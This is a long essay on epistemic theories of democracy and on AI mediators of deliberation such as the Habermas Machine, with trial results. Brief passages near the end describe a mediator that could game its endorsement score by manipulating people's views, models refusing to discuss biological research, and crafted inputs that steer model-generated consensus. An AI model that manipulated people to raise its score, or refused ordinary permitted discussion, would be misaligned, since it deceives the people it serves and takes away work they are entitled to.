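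Estlund points out that influence doesn't always destroy independence. Two residents who have read the same receipts may still make different mistakes about them. But he thinks nobody understands well enough whether real patterns of influence stay within the limits the theorem allows. The theorem also assumes two alternatives, and the town has three.

Estlund also has a moral objection. If the majority is almost infallible, an outvoted resident should conclude that she is wrong. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked this of outvoted citizens because he thought a law was legitimate only if it correctly expressed the general will, meaning what all the citizens' wills have in common. Estlund replies that the resident can reasonably treat her disagreement as evidence that the voters are less competent than the theorem requires.

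Estlund adds a thought experiment for cases where competence isn't in doubt. Of 1,000 cards, 999 carry true moral statements. Someone with no firm opinion on assisted suicide draws a card that says it is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she could grant that the card is almost certainly right without accepting what it says, because it doesn't yet seem right to her. That is an odd state of mind, and many people would say that she accepts the statement by granting that it is almost certainly true. Estlund needs only the weaker claim that reasonable citizens may refuse to form moral judgements in this way.

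### Estlund's modest standard

Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, requires much less of a majority. A decision, even a wrong one, is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that tends to do better than chance, and if all reasonable citizens could accept that no other such procedure would do better. He describes the idea as "the impartial application of intelligence to the cognitive moral question at hand".

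A procedure can meet this standard without being nearly infallible. Suppose a million voters decide ten yes-or-no questions. On six of them each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right, and on the other four only a 30 percent chance. Each voter's average chance of being right is 45 percent, worse than a coin flip, but the majority will almost certainly get the six right and the four wrong. The majority is then right 60 percent of the time, which is better than chance, and an outvoted citizen has no reason to think she is almost certainly mistaken.

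She may still have to obey. Estlund compares her to a professor who thinks his university should assign classrooms by teaching needs rather than seniority. Even if he considers the rule unjust, he has no right to take someone else's room. There are limits to how much injustice people must put up with, but within them she owes the majority obedience and can keep her own opinion.

Estlund bases his hopes for better decisions on the conditions under which citizens deliberate, so that he does not have to rank them by wisdom. These conditions include that every adult may take part, that participants sincerely address justice rather than their group's advantage, and that they judge arguments without regard to who makes them. Each person's views must also reach the others, through somebody else if necessary.

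Estlund admits that voting has a rival, which he calls Queen for a Day: after the discussion, the town picks a resident at random and lets her decide. This is fair, and it does better than chance if most residents do. There is a 15 percent chance that one of the fifteen contemptuous residents will decide, whereas a majority vote stops any small group from getting its way, whether its members are bad voters or unusually wise ones. If the jury theorem applied, it would settle the question in favor of voting, since a random voter is right only as often as the average voter. But Estlund won't rely on the theorem, and he says he knows of no strong moral argument against the lottery.

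### Landemore's case for including everyone

According to *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017), the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the bolder claim that democratic procedures are likely to produce better decisions than any undemocratic alternative, including a council of experts. She relies heavily on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which purports to show that differences in how people approach a problem matter more to a group's success than its members' average ability.

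Suppose we could score plans for a night shelter out of 100. A trained planner working alone produces a plan that scores 70. Two more planners with the same training look for the same kinds of improvement, so the three together also stop at 70. A nurse alone would reach only 50, and a man who has slept rough only 45. If these two work with the first planner, the nurse sees that the planner's design has nowhere to isolate someone with an infection, and the man sees that people with dogs won't come. With those changes the plan might reach 85, although the members of this group would average only 55 working alone, compared with 70 for the three planners.

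Landemore's *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013) concludes that, other things being equal, "more is smarter", and recommends choosing representatives at random. Participants don't have to be especially clever to be useful, which gives her an argument against rule by experts that neither Estlund nor Lafont offers.

Landemore's argument works less well when the group has only two options. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that such a choice can't meet the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem. The theorem assumes that nobody always finds the best option, but that for every other option, somebody can improve on it. With two options, a person who can improve on the worse one must move to the best. Since nobody in the model exchanges a better option for a worse one, that person always finds the best, which contradicts the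 first assumption. So the argument fits the stage at which residents draft plans better than a final yes-or-no vote.

The model also assumes that everyone scores the plans in the same way. The nurse's change is an improvement only to people who want the shelter to work, and some of the fifteen would prefer it to fail.

*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* replaces the theorem with a model of diminishing returns, in which each additional person who thinks in a familiar way adds less than the last. It favours random selection over elections or rule by the knowledgeable, but finds that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative.

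### Fairness as a way of knowing

Peter objects to the idea that democracy should track a correct answer. On that view, people who still disagree after a good discussion seem to have made a mistake, but their dissent may expose an assumption that nobody had noticed. In the town, for example, everyone might assume that the building can have only one use until a few residents keep asking why.

Under her alternative, pure epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if the process that led to it was both politically and epistemically fair. She takes her examples of epistemic fairness from the philosopher of science Helen Longino. There must be public places for criticism and public standards for judging claims, people must respond to criticism, and social or economic power must not give anyone extra intellectual authority. The result itself does not have to meet any further standard.

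Others have defended dissent by arguing that it helps a community solve its problems, an approach that goes back to John Dewey. Peter thinks this assumes people agree about aims more than they do. For example, one resident may think the problem is that people have nowhere to sleep, while another thinks it is that they sleep where shoppers can see them.

Peter's view makes it awkward to explain why people should respond to criticism. The natural answer is that criticism exposes their errors, but this seems to require that there be something for them to be wrong about. Peter can reply that knowledge is whatever emerges from properly conducted criticism. This reply is consistent, but it means nobody can say that a perfectly conducted discussion got the answer wrong.

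Lafont keeps the independent standard and uses what she calls mutual justifiability to connect it to the duty to justify. In her view, a democracy should look for the best decisions among those that people can freely accept for reasons. Deliberation suits this aim because it tests whether good arguments support a policy and whether those arguments can convince the people who must comply with it.

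Lafont's account of majority rule follows from this. A resident who loses a vote learns that she failed to convince most of the others, which doesn't show that she is wrong. If she accepts that laws need public justification, she has a reason to go along with the result for now. The burden of argument falls on her, and the town must leave her a real chance to reopen the question with better arguments. She has this reason to go along only if the others listened to her, so Lafont's account depends on genuine discussion.

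### Agreement as a by-product

Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, argues that the residents usually shouldn't aim to agree, even if they should look for decisions that everyone can accept. He borrows Elster's idea of a state that people can reach only by aiming at something else, as when someone can't fall asleep because she is trying to.

Any two agreements are equally good as agreements. If the residents wanted only agreement, they could adopt the first proposal anyone made. They argue because they think some proposals are better than others, and a consensus is worth having when it results from attention to those differences. Fuerstein compares consensus to agreement among scientists, which is good evidence only if they reached it by examining the data. If people learned that the scientists had adjusted their claims to present a united front, they would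 trust the claims less.

Trying to accommodate opponents doesn't avoid the problem. Gutmann and Thompson tentatively suggest that the state keep funding abortions but let opponents direct their taxes elsewhere. Fuerstein argues that to decide whether to accept this, a supporter of abortion rights needs to know how far her opponent would go to reach agreement. But that depends on how far he thinks she would go, which is what she is trying to decide. They can escape this circle only by asking which concessions are fair, which they will also have to argue about.

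Fuerstein's position also explains why refusing to compromise can be a proper part of deliberation. Many American campaigners for same-sex marriage rejected civil unions because they thought the compromise would preserve a degrading stigma. A theory on which everyone should seek agreement cannot easily explain why they were right to refuse.

Fuerstein allows exceptions. It matters more that drivers all keep to one side of the road than which side it is. On constitutions and religious practice, he thinks acceptance of the rules may be so important that people should try to agree, even if the decision is somewhat worse. Cohen could also reply that his participants look for reasons that will persuade everyone, so they already have to consider what is right with each proposal. Fuerstein's argument is strongest against people who would give up a good objection for the sake of harmony.

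### Contempt that survives and a good case that nobody makes

Suppose the town holds a meeting with equal speaking time, accurate information and no threats. Sixty of the 100 residents still vote to bar homeless people from the library because they find them repellent. The same meeting rejects a proposal to admit dogs to the night shelter. Admitting dogs would bring four more people indoors, but the one man who could have explained why is in hospital that week.

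The library ban is fair if fairness means only an equal say, but not if it means that people are owed a justification, because the sixty who support it have no reason to give that a homeless reader could accept. Lafont would agree that the ban fails this second test. She holds that a majority shifts the burden of argument only to the extent that its opinion reflects the better arguments, and this majority's opinion rests on revulsion rather than argument.

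Estlund can call the ban unjust however the town votes. Whether anyone must obey it depends on how unjust it is and how well the town's procedure generally works. He says a person whose moral judgement is utterly distorted may earn no credit for following that judgement, and he applies the same condition to the public. A town whose votes regularly went this way would lose its claim to obedience. By Landemore's argument, the ban is also a mistake, but adding participants won't correct it if they share the contempt.

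To object to the ban, Peter has to look for a fault in the process. The sixty broke the rule about intellectual authority if they dismissed anyone's views because that person was homeless. She might also object that people who can't use the library can't take part in later discussions as equals. If neither objection held, the ban would be legitimate and its opponents could only go on dissenting.

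Contempt played no part in the residents' vote on dogs, and they could honestly say that nobody had given them a reason to change the rule. Cohen lets a group reject a proposal on that ground. For Lafont, the man can come back next month, and the others should admit the dogs if his argument convinces them, but he sleeps outside until then. On Estlund's view, the vote may bind the town for the time being, but the meeting didn't meet his condition that somebody convey each person's views to the others. The council could satisfy it by sending someone to the hospital before the vote, or by appointing a person to speak for those who can't attend. Landemore's random selection might bring in another resident who knows about the dogs, though a body of twelve may well not include one.

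## How AI mediators of deliberation work and what trials found

The man in hospital could have sent the council a note about his dog. But if every resident sent one, somebody would have to turn a hundred notes into a proposal the town could discuss. An AI mediator does this with a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. The mediator drafts a group statement from the members' written opinions, then revises the draft in response to their criticism.

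The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built with academic colleagues. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) named it after Habermas because he held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Members of a group using the machine never talk to one another, so their conditions are quite unlike those he described.

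### From private opinions to a group statement

A group of up to five people spends about fifteen minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average about 65 words long and usually with a reason.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements based on the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
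4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements for the members to see.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner again.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
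8. The members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The researchers trained both models on earlier sessions with 2,473 people. The first model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The second learned from participants' rankings to score each statement for each person. If it scores two statements a and b for a person, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73 percent.

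The Schulze method can pick a winner from a majority cycle. It compares chains of majority wins leading from one option to another, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. On the town's original ballots, the car park beats the library with 68 votes and the library beats the shelter with 67, so the chain from the car park to the shelter has strength 67. The shelter beats the car park directly with only 65 votes, so the car park ranks above it and wins overall.

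The Schulze method also stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members favour a shelter and two favour a car park. If the model writes three slightly different shelter statements and each shelter supporter prefers a different one, the car park statement gets two first choices and each shelter statement gets one. The car park statement still can't win under this method, because it loses to each shelter statement by three to two.

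### How the machine compared with human mediators

In 2023, the researchers ran their sessions with adults living in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to privatize the National Health Service. The 5,734 participants appear to include people whose answers were used to train the system, and each comparison involved only some of the participants.

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups of six. One member of each group, chosen at random, received some training as a mediator and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators', but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

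This is a modest advantage over amateurs. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the human mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. The members also didn't write critiques in this experiment, so it compared only first drafts. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, a difference that would matter more in a town of a hundred people than in a group of five.

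Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the statements and found the machine's clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. According to the article's summary, they also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. But the detailed results show no clear difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

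The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have liked it better only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine received the critiques for some revised statements but not for others. Members gave higher rankings to the statements written using their critiques.

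### Did the groups come to agree?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. If four members of a group of five agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the score is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after people used the machine. When one member switches sides and turns a three–two split into four–one, the group's score rises by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would produce the average rise. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

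In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views wasn't enough to bring groups together. These people also wrote no critiques, so the lack of a mediator wasn't the only difference between the two experiments. But critiques probably weren't essential, because groups with human mediators didn't write them either and converged to a similar extent when the human's statement won. This suggests that mediation may produce convergence whether a person or a machine does it.

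Participants reported that their views moved closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of discussions and did not move in 60 percent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. Some must have preferred the statement without thinking they had changed their minds, perhaps because it put their own view more clearly.

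### The weight of minority views

To measure each side's influence on the statements, the researchers used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "agree" and "disagree" and measured where the opinions and the group statements fell along it. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average and had 29 percent of the weight in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36 percent in the revised statements, probably because they had criticized drafts that favoured the majority.

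This measure is rough, since a text's place on the line explained only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed. It is also better at capturing which side a statement takes than the reasons it gives. Suppose everyone in a group supports a night shelter, but one member says that it must admit dogs. A statement that leaves out the dogs could fall in the right place on the line and still omit what she most wanted to say.

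Members who changed their minds tended to move towards the majority, even though the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share of weight. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

### A sample closer to the British population

Most of the 5,734 participants came from a crowdsourcing website. Only the 200 who took part in an online citizens' assembly were a representative sample of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 paper on using AI to expand deliberation, incorrectly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

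Agreement within the groups rose about as much as before. On five questions, opinion across the whole assembly also moved in one direction.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
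| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two changes than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but that could have been chance. Every group used the machine, so we can't tell from the assembly how much opinion would have changed without it.

Unlike the citizens' juries in Queensland and Scotland, the assembly heard no expert witnesses, so opinions can change without new evidence from experts. Without witnesses, nobody corrected participants' factual errors, and the machine doesn't check facts.

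### What the trials did not measure

The trials don't show whether arguments changed people's minds. Someone might move towards a group statement because its arguments persuaded her, because it showed what her group could apparently agree on and she wanted to fit in, or simply because it was well written. Tessler and colleagues found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' opinions, which fits any of these explanations.

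Groups that saw more statements favouring the majority view didn't move further towards it, so repetition alone probably didn't cause the shift. To test whether the arguments influenced people, researchers could give some groups a complete statement, others only its conclusion, and others the same conclusion with bad arguments. If all three groups moved equally far, the arguments had little effect.

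Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, which may also have affected the results. Joshua Cohen, who described the ideal procedure, and Kugelberg suggest in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) that participants may have trusted the algorithm because they thought it more objective than it was.

*Computation and Deliberation*, by the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra in Communications of the ACM, criticizes the trials for not measuring trust, empathy or respect between participants. Many participants reported learning about other viewpoints, but understanding an opposing view doesn't necessarily make people respect the person who holds it.

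### Endorsement as a filter

The machine looks for a statement that members will rank highly. It doesn't ask whether the reasons in the statement are ones that the people bound by a decision could accept. Suppose five residents discuss the empty building and the model writes three candidates:

- A: The building should be a shelter, because people are sleeping on its steps.
- B: The town should help homeless people while protecting its shops.
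- C: The building should be a car park, because the shops need customers.

Five residents rank three statements. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Statement B beats each of the others by three to two, although only one resident ranks it first. Everyone may be able to accept B, but it doesn't specify who gets the building.

If the reason in C is instead that homeless people are repellent, and the residents' rankings stay the same, C still loses by three to two, as it did when the reason was about shops. If one of A's supporters comes to share that contempt and ranks the statements C, B, A, then C beats both of the others by three to two. C lost the first time only because too few residents shared the contempt, so a group in which most members are contemptuous could endorse a contemptuous statement, unless the language model refused to write one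 or somebody had screened the question. Tessler and colleagues did screen their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and they acknowledge that harmful opinions may lead to a harmful statement.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of what people contribute and concentrated on combining their opinions fairly. It also reports that the simulated election, in which the system predicts and combines rankings, contributed most to the statements' popularity. List describes people who talk first and vote afterwards, but here simulated votes shape the discussion from the beginning. The system chooses the first statement a member reads by using a guess at how she would rank the options, and a bare preference can influence that guess as easily as a good reason can.

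Members also don't have to answer one another. The homeowner who forgot about the dog would never hear directly from its owner. The dog's owner could criticize a statement that left the dog out, and the machine might add it, but the homeowner wouldn't have to explain why she had ignored him. The machine also sometimes proposes ideas that no member has raised. In one discussion of compulsory voting, it suggested that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them. That may have been a good compromise, but no member could be asked to defend it as her own idea.

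When members write privately, they also get equal time, can't be interrupted, and have less reason to hide an unpopular opinion. The outnumbered women in the American experiment, for example, would have had as much time as the men.

### Maps of opinion and sets of statements

Some systems show a range of opinions instead of producing a single shared statement. On Polis, people submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree. The computer scientist Sara Fish and her colleagues developed generative social choice, which uses language models to find several statements that together represent people's opinions in proportion to their support (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026).

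| System | What people contribute | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, rankings and critiques | One statement that the group ranks highly |
| Polis | Short statements and votes | A map of groups who vote alike |
| Generative social choice | Opinions in their own words | A proportional set of statements |

Polis and generative social choice make disagreement easier to see, but they don't test reasons either. The town's fifteen contemptuous residents might appear on Polis as a separate group. If a set of ten statements represented the hundred residents proportionally, the fifteen would be enough to claim one.

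### What has happened since 2024

The 2024 results come from an early demonstration with a language model that is now old. Tessler, Evans and colleagues noted in 2026 that there was still relatively little research on how well such systems work. Most later studies use AI for a different task, so they don't replicate the original trials.

One of the largest public exercises took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where officials wanted ideas for a 25-year plan. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's residents, posted 3,940 ideas on Polis in early 2025 and voted on them more than a million times. A Google tool called Sensemaker then sorted the ideas by theme and measured how much people agreed about each. It summarized the votes but didn't draft a common statement for residents to revise. The local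 broadcaster WNKY reported that the exercise inspired a national project called "We the People".

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that summaries on this scale often make people sound more united than they are and leave out uncommon views. He recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments so that they can point out mistakes.

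Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI for a task closer to mediation. Each side first set out its red lines in separate dialogues, and then the two sides worked together on statements of common ground. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that they produced such statements when many people doubted they could. Each round had at most about 120 participants, all of whom already worked for peace, so the results are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general.

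Other researchers have used AI to help people talk to one another. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested a language model as a facilitator in group chats. The member who contributed least shared more new facts than in groups without a facilitator, while the member who contributed most shared about as many. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) examined groups choosing between candidates when each member knew different things about them. Even with the more effective kind of AI facilitator, only half the groups conveyed all of the best candidate's special strengths to at least two members.

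AI can also help people prepare for deliberation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), opinions within groups converged most when members had first reflected with an AI's help, but this didn't change the overall direction of opinion change. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes an AI that asked people to give arguments for their own positions. On one proposal about guns and mental health, people with extreme views who used this AI moderated their views more than those who only reflected in writing or had an AI correct their grammar. This study comes closer to testing the effect of giving reasons, though it doesn't show that the reasons were good.

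An AI can also encourage people to hold more firmly to their positions. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for negotiations. About 37 percent of the AI's messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators'. People who talked to a human mediator came to see the disputed issues as less important, but those who talked to the AI didn't. The researchers then revised the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more.

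Tessler, Evans and colleagues think a mediator could handle large groups in stages. A thousand residents might sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could check each stage, but the seating could affect the outcome. If 300 residents opposed a plan and three sat at every table, each table's statement might favour the view of the other seven, and later stages would show little opposition. The opposition would be obvious if the same 300 filled thirty tables.

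Tessler, Evans and colleagues also ask whether people would still be honest if the statement affected a real decision. Nothing in the trials depended on the result, so participants had little reason to lie. In the town, a shopkeeper who wanted sixty parking spaces might write that he needed a hundred, hoping the machine's compromise would be sixty.

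## Whether AI-mediated deliberation can replace a designer's filter

In the early 2000s, the American system allocated donated kidneys based on how long patients had been waiting and how many extra years of life they could expect. Tessler and colleagues recount objections that the system might discriminate against older people and that it neglected how urgently some patients needed a kidney. After a twenty-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables replaced the old one.

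Every patient on the list wanted a kidney, and the formula determined how much each patient's preference counted. The formula was a designer-imposed filter, a rule that the builders of a decision system set about whose preferences count and how much.

Google DeepMind's researchers describe a similar choice in a system they built before the Habermas Machine. The system chose a group statement, and they tried different formulas for combining people's preferences. One formula gave everyone equal weight, and another considered only the person who disagreed most. Suppose such a system predicts the scores out of ten that five of the town's residents would give two statements.

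| Statement | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town should open a shelter that admits dogs | 9, 9, 8, 8, 1 | 7.0 | 1 |
| The town should help homeless people while protecting its shops | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

The first formula picks the shelter, and the second picks the vaguer statement. If the fifth resident is one of the contemptuous fifteen, the second formula in effect lets him block the shelter. Neither formula accounts for why he dislikes the shelter.

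### The case for replacing the filter

If a contemptuous resident reads what others think, answers their criticism and gives up his contempt, the clerk can count his new ballot and has no exclusion to justify. Nobody has to write a rule about contempt or decide whether a resident's worry about noise is disguised contempt.

AI might make this possible for far more people than can fit in a meeting. The kidney consultation revealed considerations the original designers had neglected, but patients waited two decades for the result, whereas a language model can draft a statement in seconds. Tessler and colleagues say that the amount of text the largest models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

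They also suggest that an AI could coach people before a group discussion by asking questions that help them clarify what they think. The man the contractor soaked left the council to work out the principle behind his complaint. A coach could ask him what he wanted the council to do differently, and he might then mention the cleaning schedule. He would have some of the solicitor's advantage without hiring a solicitor.

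The same coach could also help a contemptuous resident turn "I do not want those people here" into a reasonable paragraph about late-night noise. Elster thought that people who speak with the voice of reason expose themselves to reason. That is less likely if software finds the resident's reasons for him and answers anyone who questions them.

### Choices the designer still makes

If an AI mediator replaces a rule about contempt, designers still choose the model's training objective, whose answers it learns from, which instructions it receives, which subjects it may discuss and how the system picks a winner. Any of these choices can keep a preference from affecting the result.

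The Habermas Machine learned to predict preferences using data from volunteers on a crowdsourcing site, where people over 65 were underrepresented. Tessler and colleagues also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model predicts a resident's preferences wrongly, she may never see the statement she would have ranked first.

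The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Low and colleagues had a language model write a single statement from a group's opinions, then changed only the prompt, asking it to be specific. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement. One judge's average rating rose from 1.8 to 3.9 and the other's from 1.4 to 2.9. One judge found the specific statements more representative than the originals in 26 percent of its clear verdicts and the other in 87 percent, so the choice of judge also affects whether a design looks representative. Changing the voting rule while keeping the same rankings made much less difference.

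A developer's limits on what a model will discuss can remove a subject from deliberation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) started 6,000 discussions among AI agents about how to divide a budget for AI safety. They had to drop 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. Such refusals may be justified, but they rule out a subject before any member of the group has given a reason.

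Human deliberation has designers too: the chair of the town meeting sets the agenda, and a pollster chooses the questions. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that every method of representing what a group wants depends on design choices, which people rarely make explicit. The objection therefore shows only that the town would exchange one kind of designer's influence for another, not that AI mediation is worse than a meeting.

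That exchange could still be worthwhile, because a designer who sets up a discussion doesn't have to declare anyone's preference worthless. But if the council publishes a rule that it will ignore contemptuous rankings, the fifteen can read it and object, whereas a resident whose opinion the model misread may not know that anything went wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions about them and letting them correct the mistakes, though this would help only those who check.

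### The objection to aiming at consensus

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* he questions what sort of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce, and whether it is morally inclusive. As Zaghouani (2026) summarizes the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, optimizing for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, roughly people's freedom to work out together, through reasons, what they should accept. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as a goal that deliberation should be organized to reach. For example, people might have to agree not to use threats before they can argue properly, but this doesn't commit them to agreeing at the end.

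The objection is strongest where a disagreement is worth keeping. If three residents want the shelter to admit dogs and two don't, a statement about "meeting everyone's needs" may please all five. They would then have agreed on wording without finding out whether dogs are a problem. The residents can criticize the statement, but a system that rewards endorsement starts them with a vague one.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, applies a similar criticism to the whole design. The training target, the data and the method of aggregation each reflect an idea of what deliberation is for, as Zaghouani reports. Palomo Hernández thinks the idea behind the Habermas Machine narrows politics, oversimplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. He objects partly because the engineers had settled a political question before the participants arrived, namely whether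 a group should look for common ground or bring its conflicts into the open. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and denies that isolated people responding to a machine are deliberating at all. In his view, the machine avoids friction between people that often helps them understand one another's values.

Tessler and colleagues address several of these concerns in their 2026 paper, though they don't mention Volpe or Palomo Hernández. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. A group statement could also record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, much as Gutmann and Thompson advise people to economize on disagreement. Designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. The statements are also proposals, which people can revise or reject.

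Recording disagreement answers Volpe's objection well, provided that designers build a system to do it. The Habermas Machine learned from people's rankings of statements, and people may not rank an honest account of their disagreement highly. The adjustable voting rule supports Palomo Hernández's criticism as much as it answers it, because somebody has to choose the setting.

The promise that people can reject the result makes the machine safer, but it weakens the case that the machine can replace a designer's filter. Revel and Pénigaud likewise want such systems to help people understand themselves and one another, and they warn against using the results as binding decisions. If a statement is only advice, the town still has to vote afterwards, and the clerk will again have to decide what to do about the fifteen ballots unless the discussion has changed them.

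### Which opinions get lost

If a mediator leaves out unpopular opinions, it may filter them for being rare rather than indefensible. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether AI summaries leave out such opinions. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, 1,000 Americans gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models summarized all 1,000 opinions. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

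Opinions from people who thought they were in a minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content, such as the view that tariffs were welcome because they restarted conversations about race, scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the larger gaps.

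Of the opinions that were either rare or held by people who felt alone in them, fewer than a tenth were both. People often felt alone in common views or didn't realize that their views were rare. A mediator that asked residents whether they felt overlooked would therefore miss many unusual opinions.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model used to measure them had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgments. The models also wrote their summaries without participants' criticism. In the Habermas Machine trials, criticism increased the weight of minority opinions, so a mediator that asks for criticism may do better.

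People may also try to steer the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how strategically written contributions can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus that a model generates. A town could remove such contributions, but it would need a rule for telling an attack from a forceful opinion, and whoever wrote that rule would be designing a filter.

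### When the mediator persuades

Transformation is supposed to be better than exclusion because the resident changes his own mind, but a very persuasive mediator puts this advantage at risk. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That is welcome when the belief is false and the AI's facts are right, but the town can't assume that a skilful persuader will always be right.

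Elster's worry about people who come to believe whatever they have been saying applies equally to people whom a mediator could have talked into either side. Training an AI mediator to win endorsement adds another danger, because the system can raise its score by finding a statement that fits the residents' views or by changing those views. An observer who saw only the final endorsement couldn't tell which had happened.

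When a persuasive resident misleads one meeting, other residents can answer her. If a single AI model spoke privately to everyone in the town, it might make the same mistake a thousand times and never face a rebuttal. The town would then resemble the jury in which 101 people copied one speaker and lost almost all the benefit of their numbers.

Participants in the Habermas Machine trials almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This suggests that crude pressure was rare, but people may not notice effective persuasion, especially if they regard the machine as neutral. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching, which builds rapport, carries added risks of manipulation.

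### Agents that deliberate for people

An AI mediator still requires people to read and write. Some developers want to spare them this effort with AI representatives, programs that learn a person's views and take part in discussions on her behalf. Low and colleagues run a public platform of this kind called Habermolt. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what she thinks. While she is away, it can join discussions, write an opinion for her, rank statements and propose new ones. She can correct any of this later.

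The opinions these agents wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same few words. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own outlook on a subject replaces what the agent knows about its user.

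Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of agents with the human groups they were supposed to imitate, which had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each agent one participant's original answer and had the agents discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans ended in full agreement 51.1 percent of the time. The agents did so 85.2 percent of the time in an ordinary chat mode and 95.6 percent in a reasoning mode.

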